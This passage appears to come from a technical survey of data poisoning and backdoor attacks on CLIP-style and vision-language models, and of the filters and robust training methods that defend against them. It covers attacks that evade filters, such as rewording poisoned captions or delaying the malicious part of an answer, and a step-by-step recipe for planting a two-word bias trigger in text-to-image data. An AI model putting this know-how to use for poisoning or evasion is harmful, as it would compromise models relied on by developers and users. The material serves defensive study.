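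A filter with high recall can still fail to stop an attack. ToxicTextCLIP attacks CLIP through poisoned captions. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the attack's poisoned examples, but the attack success rate (ASR) went from 93.1% to 94.0%. The percentages are consistent with 900 poisoned examples, of which about 78 would have remained. The examples that TraceGuard missed were enough to keep the attack working. In a follow-up, removing only the detected examples left an ASR of 79.0%, while removing all the poisoned ones lowered it to 1.6%.

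An attacker may also know how the filter works. Li and colleagues simulated this by varying the wording of the poisoned text, altering the pictures to fit in better with their neighbours, or doing both. Varying the wording alone did not change the filter's recall on BadCLIP++ or MP-Nav. Changing both the wording and the pictures hid nearly all BadCLIP++ examples in some tests, but the attack then succeeded less than 10% of the time even without a defence. This is consistent with the argument about collective influence, since hiding the shared pattern should weaken the attack.

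The prediction failed for an attack on image search that uses an ordinary word as its trigger. New wording lowered TraceGuard's recall from 100% to 12.7%. Without filtering, the attack remained about as strong as before, while the attack success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%. These results varied a lot between training runs, but the drop in recall is too large to dismiss. TraceGuard makes evasion harder for some attacks, but it should not be the only defence against someone who has studied it.

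Its running time is manageable. On a machine with six H100 GPUs, the timed steps took between about half an hour and an hour for 100,000 examples, and three to four hours for nearly 600,000. The time grew roughly in proportion to dataset size, but nobody has reported a run on hundreds of millions of pairs.

### Filtering instruction data with a poisoned model

Instruction tuning gives a developer another option, because a VLM's answers provide more evidence than an embedding does. Huang, Xie and colleagues published the filter EVO-Detect in *Beyond Static Cues* (October 2026). The developer fine-tunes a VLM on the suspect data, letting it learn any backdoor, then runs the training examples through it and checks how it begins each answer. After removing the suspicious examples, the developer fine-tunes again from a clean start.

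EVO-Detect follows two signals through the first five tokens of the answer. One is how the model divides its attention between the picture and the text, and how much that division changes from one token to the next. The other comes from running the example three times: complete, with only the text, and with only the picture. The gap between the two reduced versions at token $t$ is

$$g_t=\mathrm{JS}(p_t,\,p_t^{\text{image}})-\mathrm{JS}(p_t,\,p_t^{\text{text}})$$

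where $p_t$ is the model's set of probabilities for the next token given the complete example, and the other two are its probabilities given only the picture or only the text. JS, the Jensen–Shannon distance, is 0 when two sets of probabilities are the same and grows as they differ.

If a trigger word controls the answer, removing the picture changes little and removing the text changes a lot, so $g_t$ is large and positive. If a patch in the picture controls the answer, $g_t$ is negative. Answers to ordinary questions about a picture usually depend on both the picture and the text.

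Some clean examples also depend mainly on one input. EVO-Detect therefore compares each example with a small pool of clean reference examples (64 in the main tests) and with harmless but unusual examples, such as noisy pictures. It flags an example only if that example scores higher than about 90% of these unusual examples.

Huang and colleagues tested it with Qwen3-VL and InternVL2.5 on four datasets and compared it with two earlier filters, BYE and TCAP, which look only at attention:

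| Filter | ASR, image triggers | ASR, text triggers | ASR, combined triggers | Performance on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 74.9% |
| BYE | 69.7% | 83.4% | 81.3% | 70.0% |
| TCAP | 36.0% | 43.4% | 71.8% | 70.7% |
| EVO-Detect | 2.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% | 74.4% |

Results were weaker than average on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, where text triggers still worked 11–17% of the time. The method needs little reference data, since pools of 16 or 32 examples did about as well as pools of 64. Up to 5% poison in the pool did little harm with simple triggers, but at 10% detection became much worse.

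The filter needs to check several tokens of the answer. When it checked only the first, image triggers still worked 85.8% of the time after filtering, compared with 2.0% when it checked five. An attacker can exploit this limited window by making the malicious part of the answer start later. Delayed attacks with combined triggers succeeded about 40% of the time after filtering with the standard window. A window of 12 tokens lowered that to between 3% and 13% but required more computation.

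EVO-Detect takes about four seconds per example, so an instruction set the size of LLaVA's (158,000 examples) would take about a week on one graphics processor. Three million pairs would take more than four months. The method therefore suits fine-tuning data, and a developer can divide the work between machines. Huang and colleagues report accuracy as an F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flagged examples that are poisoned. That share falls when poison is rarer, so their scores of 77–97% on ScienceQA would not carry over to a dataset with much less poison.

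### Most removed examples are clean

Poisoned examples are rare in most realistic attacks on web data, so even a good filter removes far more clean examples than poisoned ones. Suppose a dataset of one million pairs contains 100 poisoned ones, and each filter performs at its average in the tests by Li and colleagues:

| Filter | Poisoned pairs removed | Clean pairs removed | Poisoned share of removals |
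|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 37 | 45,500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| VDC | 47 | 230,000 | 1 in 4,900 |
| TraceGuard | 98 | 54,000 | 1 in 550 |

TraceGuard leaves two poisoned pairs in this example, which is fewer than almost any known attack needs, but it also removes 5.4% of the clean data. That may be acceptable for a web dataset, since developers routinely discard much more for poor quality. However, the clean data it removes may mainly cover rare subjects or come from one source, so the developer should compare what was removed with what remains.

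The proportions are very different in a small, heavily poisoned dataset. If an attacker poisons 2% of a 158,000-example instruction set, the same recall and false positive rate would remove about 3,100 poisoned examples and 8,400 clean ones. More than a quarter of the removed examples would be poisoned, so a reviewer who checked a few dozen would soon see what the attacker had done.

A reviewer who picked 100 pairs at random from those removed from the web dataset would have about a one in six chance of seeing at least one poisoned pair. Sorting the removed pairs by shared phrases and similar pictures gives a better chance, because the poisoned ones should fall into a few groups. A removal is weak evidence about any one pair or the person who supplied it, and TraceGuard removes examples even from data with no poison. Li and colleagues warn against treating a removal as proof that a contributor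 acted maliciously.

How many planted pairs a filter must catch depends on the attack. If an attacker has planted 1,000 patched pairs and a backdoor needs about 300, the filter has to catch more than 70% of them. Targeted poisoning has worked with three pairs, so a filter would have to catch at least 98 of 100 planted pairs to leave fewer than three. A developer can combine filters by removing every pair that either the CLIP score or TraceGuard flags. At their average false-positive rates, this would discard at most 10% of the clean data. Even when TraceGuard chooses the wrong set, the combination would still catch a pair whose image and caption plainly don't match.

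## Telling a planted trigger from a bias in the data

A web dataset can contain what looks like a planted trigger with no known attacker behind it. In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) ran their local-density detector on CC3M, the Conceptual Captions dataset, without adding any poison, and looked through the images it ranked as most unusual. Some were placeholders for images that were no longer available. Others were near-identical pictures of a birthday cake, all captioned "the birthday cake with candles in the form of number icon".

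The cake appears 798 times, in about 0.03% of the dataset. That is more than twice the 300 or so patched pictures that Carlini and Terzis needed for a backdoor in the same dataset. The cake is still rare enough for the detector to flag, because a random batch of 2,048 pictures contains less than one cake on average.

### Recovering the pattern

To find out whether models had learned the cake as a trigger, Huang and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse, a method that searches for a pattern able to push any picture towards a chosen output. The search adjusts a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. A picture $x$ then becomes

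$$x'=m\odot\Delta+(1-m)\odot x$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. In 250 small steps, the search tries to minimise

$$d\big(f(x'),t\big)+\alpha\lVert m\rVert_1+\beta\,\big[\mathrm{TV}(m)+\mathrm{TV}(\Delta)\big]$$

Here $f(x')$ is the embedding of the changed picture, $t$ is the embedding of the cake caption, and $d$ shrinks as the two embeddings become more similar. The second term penalises a pattern that covers much of the picture. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises speckle. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each penalty counts.

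They ran the search on their own CLIP model, trained on CC3M, and on a public model from the OpenCLIP project, trained on the larger CC12M. When they added the recovered patterns to ImageNet test pictures, the ASR was 92.38% on their own model and 98.92% on the public one. As a control, they searched twice for a pattern to make pictures match "a photo of great white shark". The ASRs for those patterns were only 45.37% and 13.09%.

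This is good evidence that a cake picture can act as a trigger, but much weaker evidence that the 798 copies are the reason. The cake search started from a real cake picture covering the whole image, while the shark searches started from random values, which gave the cake search a large advantage. A church with a birthday cake pasted over it is also partly a picture of a birthday cake, so the model is not entirely wrong to label it as one. The public model was trained on a different collection from the one in which the team counted the copies, yet its success rate was higher. A better test would be to train one model on CC3M with the copies and another without them, then try the same pattern on both.

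The copies don't show how they got into the dataset, whatever their effect on the models. A stock-image site that gave many versions of one icon the same description would leave the same traces as an attacker who wanted to use a cake as a trigger.

### Why the data alone can't settle the question

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) argues that the ambiguity between a planted trigger and a bias in the data is unavoidable. Statistical methods for removing planted data usually assume that the clean data follow a known distribution, such as a bell curve, so they treat values far from the centre as suspicious. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, a trigger is another feature that tends to appear with a certain label, as whiskers do with "cat".

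They support this with examples, not a formal proof of impossibility. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet and left the labels alone. The trained classifier was then more likely to predict "cat" whenever they put a hat on something else. To find these poisoned examples, a filter would need the information that cats seldom wear hats.

Natural backdoors are patterns that act as triggers although nobody planted them. For example, an ordinary ImageNet classifier tends to label a picture "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to it, even when the picture shows something else. In CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, antlers have the same effect for "deer".

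The argument concerns only what the examples contain, so it doesn't rule out evidence about where they came from, such as a picture that no longer matches its published hash. It also concerns every conceivable trigger, but a defender may be content to catch the likely ones. The same square in the corner of 1,500 unrelated pictures, all with banana captions, is hard to explain innocently, whereas pictures of cats in hats are easy to explain that way.

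A filter therefore has to assume something about what poison looks like. Each assumption also fits some innocent data and misses some poison:

| Filter | What it assumes about poison | Innocent data that fit | Poison that doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | The caption doesn't match the picture | Placeholders for deleted pictures | Shadowcast |
| Local density | The picture is isolated from others | The birthday cakes | Patched bananas with true captions |
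| TraceGuard | The examples share unusual links between pictures and texts | Loosely captioned pictures among tidy ones | BadCLIP++ at low poisoning rates |
| EVO-Detect | The answer depends on only the picture or only the text | Questions that a model can answer without the picture | Answers whose malicious part comes late |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be a model's average output on examples with a certain feature when its training set contains exactly $k$ examples with that feature. The output here is how strongly the model favours the example's label over the alternatives. The strength of the feature is

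$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

or how much one more example helps. A successful trigger does nothing before the model sees poison and works reliably afterwards, so $g$ has to rise steeply somewhere in between.

To estimate these strengths, they trained 100,000 small classifiers per attack on random parts of CIFAR-10. In seven of eight attacks, the estimates ranked poisoned examples above clean ones with an AUC of at least 97%. In the eighth, 5% of the data were poisoned and the AUC was 60.9%. Half of those poisoned examples were enough to teach the trigger completely, so another one added nothing and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on smaller random subsets raised the AUC for this attack to 99.3%. In one of the eight attacks, removing the highest-scoring 10% of examples and retraining raised accuracy on triggered pictures from 19.9% to 85.1%.

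Nobody could train 100,000 CLIP models to check a dataset, but the reasoning behind the method is useful. If a planted trigger isn't the strongest feature, some natural feature would serve an attacker better, and there is no reason to remove the weaker trigger first. The method finds dangerous patterns whether or not anyone planted them. Some methods, including *EX-RAY* (2021), try to tell injected triggers from natural features by looking for differences between them inside a neural network. By Khaddaj and colleagues' argument, these methods must also assume something about how the two differ.

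### Natural backdoors and planted objects

Natural backdoors seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) found 315 natural backdoors in 56 normally trained models from the internet, with at least one in every model. One was a patch covering 0.9% of the picture, which made an ordinary ImageNet classifier put 93.8% of 50,000 pictures into the same class. For comparison, a planted patch in a poisoned model covered 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the output for 90% of the test reviews.

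Tao and colleagues name the composition of the training data as the main cause of the 315 patterns that an attacker could use. Existing scanners for planted backdoors found at most 65 of them, so a developer who relies on such a scanner can miss most of the patterns.

Attackers can also use everyday objects as planted triggers. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2022) searched two public image collections for objects that often appear beside many other things, such as jeans, which appear with guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. They gave the pictures containing jeans a false label and trained a classifier on them along with correctly labelled pictures without jeans. They call the results natural backdoors, but the trigger works only because someone has changed the labels.

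With 20% of the training data relabelled, the triggers succeeded 68% of the time on average. A developer would probably notice that accuracy on clean pictures fell from 79% to 72%, and few attackers control a fifth of a dataset. More worryingly, four standard defences failed. The best of them detected about 65% of the poisoned pictures, but removing the pictures it flagged and retraining lowered the attack's success by only 4%.

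These photographs contain no edited pixels, so the false labels are the only evidence of the attack. In a captioned dataset, checking the captions might catch them. But an attacker could in principle contribute only genuine, accurately captioned photographs and deceive through selection, choosing them so that chairs nearly always appear with jeans.

### How biases and backdoors interact

An attacker can exploit a bias that is already in a model without poisoning it. In *Everyone's a little bit racist*, Cerreta and Costa (2026) search for changes to pictures that make a deployed classifier reveal information it was never meant to give, when all they can do is send it pictures. They turned a commercial-grade filter for sexually explicit images into a crude classifier of people's demographic group. Searching for poisoned examples would not have prevented this, because there were none.

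Skewed data can also limit where a planted trigger works. Suppose an attacker puts a patch only on product photographs with white backgrounds and captions them as bananas. The rule "banana if there is a patch" and the rule "banana if there is a patch on a white background" fit these examples equally well. If the model learns the narrower rule, the patch does nothing on a holiday photograph or a scanned form. A developer who tests only those styles would wrongly conclude that the patch is harmless.

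An attacker can also use such contrasts on purpose. Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, planted biases that were meant to appear only when a user's request contained two ordinary words together. For "president" and "writing", the planted trait was a bald president with a red tie. They prepared the training data in four steps:

1. They had GPT-4 write picture descriptions that contained both words and the trait, and had an image generator such as Midjourney draw them.
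2. They deleted the trait from the captions. Each caption was still true, but no longer mentioned baldness or the tie.
3. They discarded pairs with a CLIP similarity below 0.3, the threshold used for LAION-400M, so all the remaining poison would pass that filter.
4. They added unbiased pictures whose captions contained only one of the two words, to teach the model that one word was not enough.

This took 400 poisoned images and cost $12–18 per attack. The table gives the share of pictures that showed the trait when they gave Stable Diffusion XL a variety of requests:

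| Trigger words and trait | Both words, clean model | Both words, poisoned model | One word, clean model | One word, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "President" and "writing": bald, red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 4.4% | 9.8% |
| "Chinese" and "eating": an old person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 27.6% | 36.2% |
| "Professor" and "cinematic": a woman | 8.6% | 68.5% | 15.3% | 48.8% |

The pictures matched the requests about as well as before, so users had little reason to suspect anything. Requiring two words worked well for the president but badly for the professor, where one word was often enough to activate the trigger.

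The second row shows that a planted bias can be hard to notice when the clean model already has the same bias. The clean model drew an old person in 43.9% of the pictures, and the poisoned model did so in 68.8%. Someone without the clean model for comparison could easily mistake the higher figure for an ordinary stereotype. The bias increased by a factor of only 1.6 here, while the other two rows fit the four- to eightfold increase reported in the paper's abstract.

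Searching for such a bias without knowing the words also takes a lot of computation. A thousand nouns and a thousand verbs or adjectives make a million combinations, and measuring each one requires many pictures. Tools for finding ordinary biases may not help much either. *AutoDebias* (2025) cites an earlier test in which OpenBias, a detector of biases in image generators, could not reliably find planted ones, and attributes this to OpenBias being designed for naturally occurring biases.

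Text models can also have planted biases. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes film-review classifiers that learned to treat mentions of strong male actors as negative. The attack succeeded 100% of the time at poisoning rates of 3% or more, and the classifiers learned more than a memorised phrase.

Neither experiment tested a model that takes images as input. Training CLIP on the pairs that Naseh and colleagues made would probably strengthen the link between red ties and the word "president", but how strong that link would become is an open question.

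### What a filter removes from clean data

Li and colleagues ran TraceGuard on data without any planted poison, so everything it removed was a false alarm. They tested three datasets separately, as well as a mixture with equal numbers of examples from those three and from CIRR, a dataset whose texts describe how one picture differs from another.

| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed from the mixture |
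|---|---|---|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| COCO, training set | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation set | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| CIRR | – | 25.8% |
| All four | – | 20.0% |

TraceGuard always removes some examples, because it defaults to the smallest fraction among its options when no group stands out. This explains some removal in each test, but not the jump from 5% to 41% in CC3M. That jump probably occurs because TraceGuard ranks each example against the rest of the dataset, and CC3M's web captions fit their pictures more loosely than COCO's do, so ordinary CC3M pairs stand out in the mixture.

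The filter also changes the make-up of the dataset. CC3M's share fell from 25% to 18%, while the combined share of the two COCO sets rose from 50% to 59%. Filtering each source separately would avoid much of this shift, but an attacker could then spread the poison so thinly across several sources that no single one contains a noticeable group.

Rare subjects can be mistaken for poison for a similar reason. Suppose a dataset contains 400 pictures of a regional festival, all from one website and with similar captions. A public CLIP model that has seen few such festivals may place them near pictures of carnivals and weddings. The festival captions then share a phrase but don't match the captions of neighbouring pictures, which is the pattern TraceGuard uses to recognise poison.

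On CC3M, TraceGuard removed 43.5% of the clean examples that ranked in the top 10% on at least three of its six measurements, but only 2.8% of those that ranked that high on none. If it removed the festival's pictures at the higher rate, 174 of the 400 would be lost, while the dataset as a whole would lose only 5%. In the COCO validation set, however, TraceGuard was less likely to remove the examples with several high rankings.

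Li and colleagues broke down the removals by source, but not by the people, places or languages in the examples, so their results can't show whether some groups of people had more pictures removed than others.

Huang and colleagues provide a less direct check. They used their density detector to remove 10% of each of eight poisoned versions of CC3M, retrained CLIP on the rest, and tested classifiers that used its features on seven image datasets. Average accuracy changed by less than one point in six of the eight cases. In one of the other two, it fell by 3.1 points, and accuracy at recognising food fell by 7.3 points. One comparison can't show whether the filter or chance caused that loss, but it shows that an average can hide a much larger change in one subject.

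A developer can measure this by comparing removal rates across sources, languages and the subjects that captions mention. If a filter removes 5% of all examples, a group of 400 should lose about 20, with a standard deviation of about 4. The real variation is larger because similar examples tend to be kept or removed together, but a group that loses 40 or more is still worth checking by hand. So is a sample of the removed pictures, since captions don't mention everyone who appears in them.

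### A triage procedure

When a filter or reviewer finds a group of examples with a shared pattern, four checks help to decide what to do with it.

1. Trace the examples to their sources. For each one, the developer records the website or supplier, the date of collection and whether the picture still matches its hash. Pictures from several recently resold domains deserve much more suspicion than pictures that a stock-image site has published for years. This check gives the most direct evidence about intent.

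2. Count the repetitions. The developer needs to know how many examples contain the pattern and how often it appears with the same words. If 0.1% of all captions mention bananas but 90% of the captions for pictures with the pattern do, the pattern makes "banana" 900 times as likely. It also helps to compare the copies closely. Real objects vary in size, angle and lighting, while a pasted patch often doesn't, although the same is true of logos and watermarks.

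3. Test the pictures with the pattern removed. The developer covers the pattern with a blur of its surroundings and gives the pictures to a model trained on the suspect data. As a control, they cover an equally large area elsewhere in each picture. If the answers change only when the pattern is covered, the model relies on it. A negative result says little about clean-label poison, because a patched banana without its patch is still a banana. The test is also unsuitable for faint patterns that cover the whole picture.

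4. Add the pattern to unrelated pictures. A few hundred are enough, since 400 pictures give a margin of error of about five percentage points. Some should be in the same style as the suspect examples, in case the trigger works only there, and others in different styles. The developer compares the results with those for another pattern of the same size and, if they can afford it, with a model trained without the suspect group.

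The last two checks measure what a pattern does to the model, not who put it there. A tennis ball would look as guilty as a planted patch. If the source is suspicious as well, poisoning is the better explanation, but often the first check will settle nothing. The developer can then decide by the effect:

| Example | Source | Effect on unrelated pictures | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same patch on many subjects | Several resold domains | Strong | Remove the group and review everything else from those domains |
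| Birthday cakes | Unknown | Strong | Keep one copy and test again after retraining |
| Tennis balls | Ordinary | Strong | Keep them and add pictures of tennis balls beside other things, with accurate captions |
| A photographer's watermark | Ordinary | None | Keep the pictures |
| A regional festival | Ordinary | None | Put back any pictures that the filter removed |

Keeping one cake picture is safer than keeping ten, because targeted poisoning has worked with as few as three pairs. Deleting copies loses little information when they are nearly identical. When the pictures differ and show something rare, it is better to add examples that break the link than to delete any. For instance, if presidents in a dataset nearly always wear red ties, the developer can look for pictures of presidents who don't.

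If the source remains unknown, the developer should treat the pattern as a possible trigger without accusing whoever supplied the data. The developer should add the pattern to the tests for the finished model, and keep the removed examples and the results of each check in case the same supplier or pattern turns up again.

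## Training on data that may still contain poison

A filter can leave enough poison for an attack to succeed, as TraceGuard did with ToxicTextCLIP, and triage often leaves some examples of unknown origin in the dataset. Developers can reduce the effect of the remaining poison by changing how the model trains, which is called robust training.

Suppose a poisoned pair consists of a church image with a trigger patch and a caption about a banana. A robust training method can replace the caption, leave the pair out of the contrastive loss, or add a penalty that makes triggers harder to learn. Because nobody knows which pairs are poisoned, these changes also affect clean pairs and may reduce the model's accuracy.

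### Giving pictures other captions

RoCLIP, an early method for CLIP, regularly swaps captions. In *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023) base the method on the observation that clean pairs reinforce one another early in training. Thousands of dog photographs with dog captions change the weights in similar directions, so the image and caption embeddings quickly move closer together. A few church photographs with a trigger patch and the caption "banana" lack this reinforcement, so their embeddings remain far from those of the banana captions for a while.

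RoCLIP uses this delay in four steps:

1. It keeps a pool of caption embeddings, equal in number to 2% of the dataset. New captions replace the oldest after every batch.
2. It varies the training data by cropping, flipping, recolouring or blurring pictures, and by replacing, swapping or deleting words in captions. This is called augmentation.
3. In every third epoch (a full pass through the data), it pairs each picture with the most similar caption in the pool and computes the loss with that caption.
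4. In the other epochs, it trains on the augmented pictures with their own captions.

A dog photograph usually gets another caption about a dog. The patched photograph of a church gets a caption about a church or something unrelated, and rarely one about a banana.

On one million pairs from Conceptual Captions, RoCLIP cut the success of targeted poisoning from 93.75% to 12.5%, or from 15 of 16 target pictures to two. A patch backdoor went from 78% to 0%. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 9.6% to 6.6%, although classifiers trained on the encoder's features improved from 22.2% to 24.1%. (All these accuracies are low because a million pairs is very little data for CLIP.)

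Augmentation alone provided much of the protection. In a smaller test with 100,000 pairs, it lowered the success rate of targeted poisoning from 75% to 12.5% and that of the patch backdoor from about 40% to 0.3%. Adding the pool brought both to zero, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.9% to 67.1%. Training took about 6% longer, almost entirely because of the augmentation. The patch was always in the top left corner, where cropping can easily remove it, so augmentation may help less against a pattern that covers the whole picture.

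### Holding back doubtful pairs

The same team's next method, SafeCLIP, tries to keep poisoned pairs out of the contrastive loss altogether. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, divide the data into a safe set and a risky set:

1. For five epochs, the model compares pictures only with pictures and captions only with captions. Patched churches end up near other churches, and banana captions near other captions about fruit. To keep the patched pictures from forming their own cluster, the method matches each picture with its nearest neighbour in a random pool.
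2. For one epoch, the model trains on all pairs with CLIP's loss, but in steps about a hundredth of the usual size. Groups of pictures and captions that belong together move slightly closer.
3. SafeCLIP measures the similarity $s_i$ of every pair and fits two bell curves to the results. Pairs that very probably belong to the curve with the higher average go into the safe set.
4. The model trains with CLIP's loss on the safe pairs only. It still learns from the risky pairs, but from their pictures and captions separately.
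5. After each epoch, SafeCLIP scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

The probability in the third step is

$$p_i=\frac{w_1N_1(s_i)}{w_1N_1(s_i)+w_2N_2(s_i)}$$

where $N_1$ is the height of the upper curve at $s_i$, $N_2$ is the height of the lower one, and the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the shares of pairs that each curve accounts for. A pair is safe if $p_i$ exceeds 0.9.

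The second step has to be brief. Without it, 12.3% of the poisoned pairs entered the safe set. One slow epoch reduced this to 0.09%, but a second epoch raised it to 6.8% because the model had begun to learn the false captions.

On the full Conceptual Captions dataset, five attacks that succeeded 58–100% of the time against ordinary CLIP succeeded at most 0.3% of the time against SafeCLIP. ImageNet accuracy was 19.4% for ordinary CLIP, 18.2% for SafeCLIP and 5.8% for RoCLIP. The comparison is somewhat unfair to RoCLIP, which trained for 24 epochs while the others trained for 48. The researchers stopped it early because longer training weakens its defence. SafeCLIP added about 30% to the training time.

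Its main weakness is that it starts with little usable data. The first safe set contained 18% of three million pairs, 11% of one million and only 6% of 100,000. It also separates poisoned pairs from clean ones poorly for some triggers. When Huang and colleagues compared it with their local-density detector, it ranked poisoned pairs above clean ones 83% of the time for a patch, but only 47% of the time for a clean-label attack, which is no better than guessing.

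### Matching parts of pictures with words

RoCLIP chooses a new caption by comparing one embedding for the whole picture with one for the whole caption, which can hide a mismatch in a detail. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment*, propose OTCCLIP, which compares regions of the picture with individual tokens of the caption. It calculates

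$$\min_{T}\sum_{u,v}T_{uv}\,(1-S_{uv})$$

where $S_{uv}$ is the similarity between region $u$ and token $v$. Each region has a fixed amount of weight to distribute among the tokens, and each token must receive a fixed amount. $T_{uv}$ is the amount sent from $u$ to $v$. The total cost is low only if most parts of the picture and caption have a good counterpart. In practice, OTCCLIP adds a term to this sum that makes the minimum faster to find.

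OTCCLIP gives each picture the cheapest caption from a pool of 10,000. It also adds the matching cost to the training loss, so that an imperfect new caption affects mainly the regions it fits. Zhang and colleagues report these results for one million pairs:

| Method | Targeted poisoning | Patch backdoor | Blended backdoor | Zero-shot accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 93.8% | 93.3% | 99.3% | 9.6% |
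| RoCLIP | 56.3% | 11.7% | 23.7% | 6.6% |
| SafeCLIP | 6.3% | 0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| OTCCLIP | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 10.5% |

OTCCLIP's lead in accuracy is uncertain. The models trained for different numbers of epochs, and the figures for the other three methods are identical to those in the RoCLIP and SafeCLIP papers, so they were probably copied from there. The attack results also vary a lot between papers. RoCLIP let through 12.5% of targeted attacks on a million pairs in its own paper, none in the SafeCLIP paper and 56.3% in the OTCCLIP paper.

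Zhang and colleagues give the rate for targeted poisoning as 0.05% in one place and 0.5% in another, so it is also unclear how much poison OTCCLIP withstood. The lower rate may be the right one, because four of their success rates for undefended models are identical to figures in the SafeCLIP paper, which used poisoning rates of at most 0.15% in its main tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the matching needs more computation than CLIP's ordinary comparison, which could become a problem with very large datasets.

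### Robust instruction tuning

A developer who fine-tunes a VLM can afford to train it twice. BYE, a 2025 method by Rong and colleagues, uses the first run to find the poison. As Li and colleagues describe it, the developer fine-tunes the model on the suspect data and then measures its attention entropy on each example:

$$H=-\sum_{j}a_j\log a_j$$

Here $a_j$ is the share of the model's attention that goes to region $j$ of the picture. If a picture has 576 regions and the attention is spread evenly, $H$ is 6.4. If the attention is split evenly among only four regions covered by a patch, $H$ is 1.4. BYE groups the examples by entropy. The developer then removes the suspicious group and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on the rest.

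A trigger word in the question, or a faint pattern over the whole picture, need not concentrate attention in one place. This may be why BYE did poorly in the EVO-Detect tests, though the developers of a competing filter ran those tests.

Other methods train only once and use regularisation, which means adding penalties to the loss to discourage unwanted solutions. Robust Instruction Tuning (RobustIT), published by Xun and colleagues in 2025, is one of these. Another comes from Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense*. They show the model each picture $x$ together with a copy $\tilde x$ in which they have masked, shuffled or replaced a small region with noise. The training loss is

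$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda_1\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert^2+\lambda_2\cos(p,\tilde p)+\lambda_3\max(0,\,H_0-H(p))$$

$L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the answer. The second term keeps the model's internal features $\phi$ similar for both versions, so that no small region has too much influence. The third penalises similar probabilities $p$ and $\tilde p$ for the next word, because a backdoored answer tends to stay the same even when the rest of the picture changes. The last term applies when the entropy $H(p)$ falls below $H_0$, which means the model is overconfident.

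The third term is questionable because hiding a small part of a clean picture shouldn't change the right answer much either, so the term also penalizes correct answers. This may explain some of the loss in quality on clean pictures, where the score on CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions, fell from 98.9 to 89.4.

Fang and colleagues poisoned 5% of an instruction set so that triggers made three older VLMs (OpenFlamingo, Otter and BLIP-2) write "banana". On OpenFlamingo, six attacks that had succeeded 97–99% of the time still succeeded 27–59% of the time after the defence, and results for the other two models were similar. The defence therefore weakens a backdoor but doesn't remove it, and it roughly doubles the computation for training. Every test used 5% poison, so the paper's claim that the defence works at very low poisoning rates is untested.

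### The cost compared with filtering

Li and colleagues compared TraceGuard with RoCLIP, SafeCLIP and Semantic Shield, a 2024 method that also restricts which links between pictures and words CLIP can learn. Each cell gives the reduction in the attack's success rate, then the change in performance on clean data, both in percentage points. A negative first number means the attack became more successful.

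| Attack | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | Semantic Shield | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | 0 / −13.0 | 12.5 / −76.8 | 0 / +2.2 | 100 / +1.1 |
| MM-Poison | 20.8 / −59.0 | 19.8 / −74.5 | −24.6 / +0.3 | 19.8 / −0.5 |
| BadCLIP | 0 / +25.5 | 0.1 / −2.6 | 19.0 / −23.5 | 69.7 / +0.3 |
| BadCLIP++ | 85.4 / −5.2 | 64.4 / −25.2 | 27.0 / −23.6 | 88.2 / −2.4 |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 92.9 / −17.8 | 4.6 / −55.4 | −1.4 / −6.8 | −0.9 / −1.2 |

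MM-Poison is the attack that made searches for sheep return aeroplanes. RoCLIP and TraceGuard reduced its effect by almost the same amount, but RoCLIP lowered clean performance by 59 points and TraceGuard lowered it by half a point.

These tests probably make robust training look worse than it is. Most of the CLIP attacks used only 100,000 pairs, so SafeCLIP's initial safe set, about 6% of the data, held only about 6,000. The undefended models were also surprisingly accurate. A model that lost 76.8 points under SafeCLIP must have scored at least 76.8% without it, while models trained from scratch on one to three million pairs reached only 10–19% on ImageNet. Either the clean test was much easier than ImageNet, or training began from a pretrained model, which RoCLIP and SafeCLIP were not designed for. SafeCLIP is still likely to reduce accuracy sharply for a developer with a small dataset.

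RobustIT could harm VLMs just as much. It reduced the success of MP-Nav by 94.3 points and that of another attack, VL-Trojan, by 96.6, but clean performance fell by 36.8 and 92.4 points. A model that can barely answer ordinary questions also seldom gives the attacker's answer, so a low attack success rate is hard to interpret without the clean score. TraceGuard reduced attack success by nearly as much, while clean performance fell by only 14.2 and 1.2 points. Against Shadowcast, however, clean performance fell less with RobustIT (13.7 points) than with TraceGuard (18.8).

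### When to add robust training to a filter

Filtering should come first, since it usually has smaller drawbacks. Robust training is most useful against poison that a filter can't remove well enough. After TraceGuard had failed against ToxicTextCLIP, RoCLIP lowered the attack's success by 92.9 points, but it also lowered clean performance by 17.8 points.

How much poison remains also matters:

| Method | Poisoning rate | Result |
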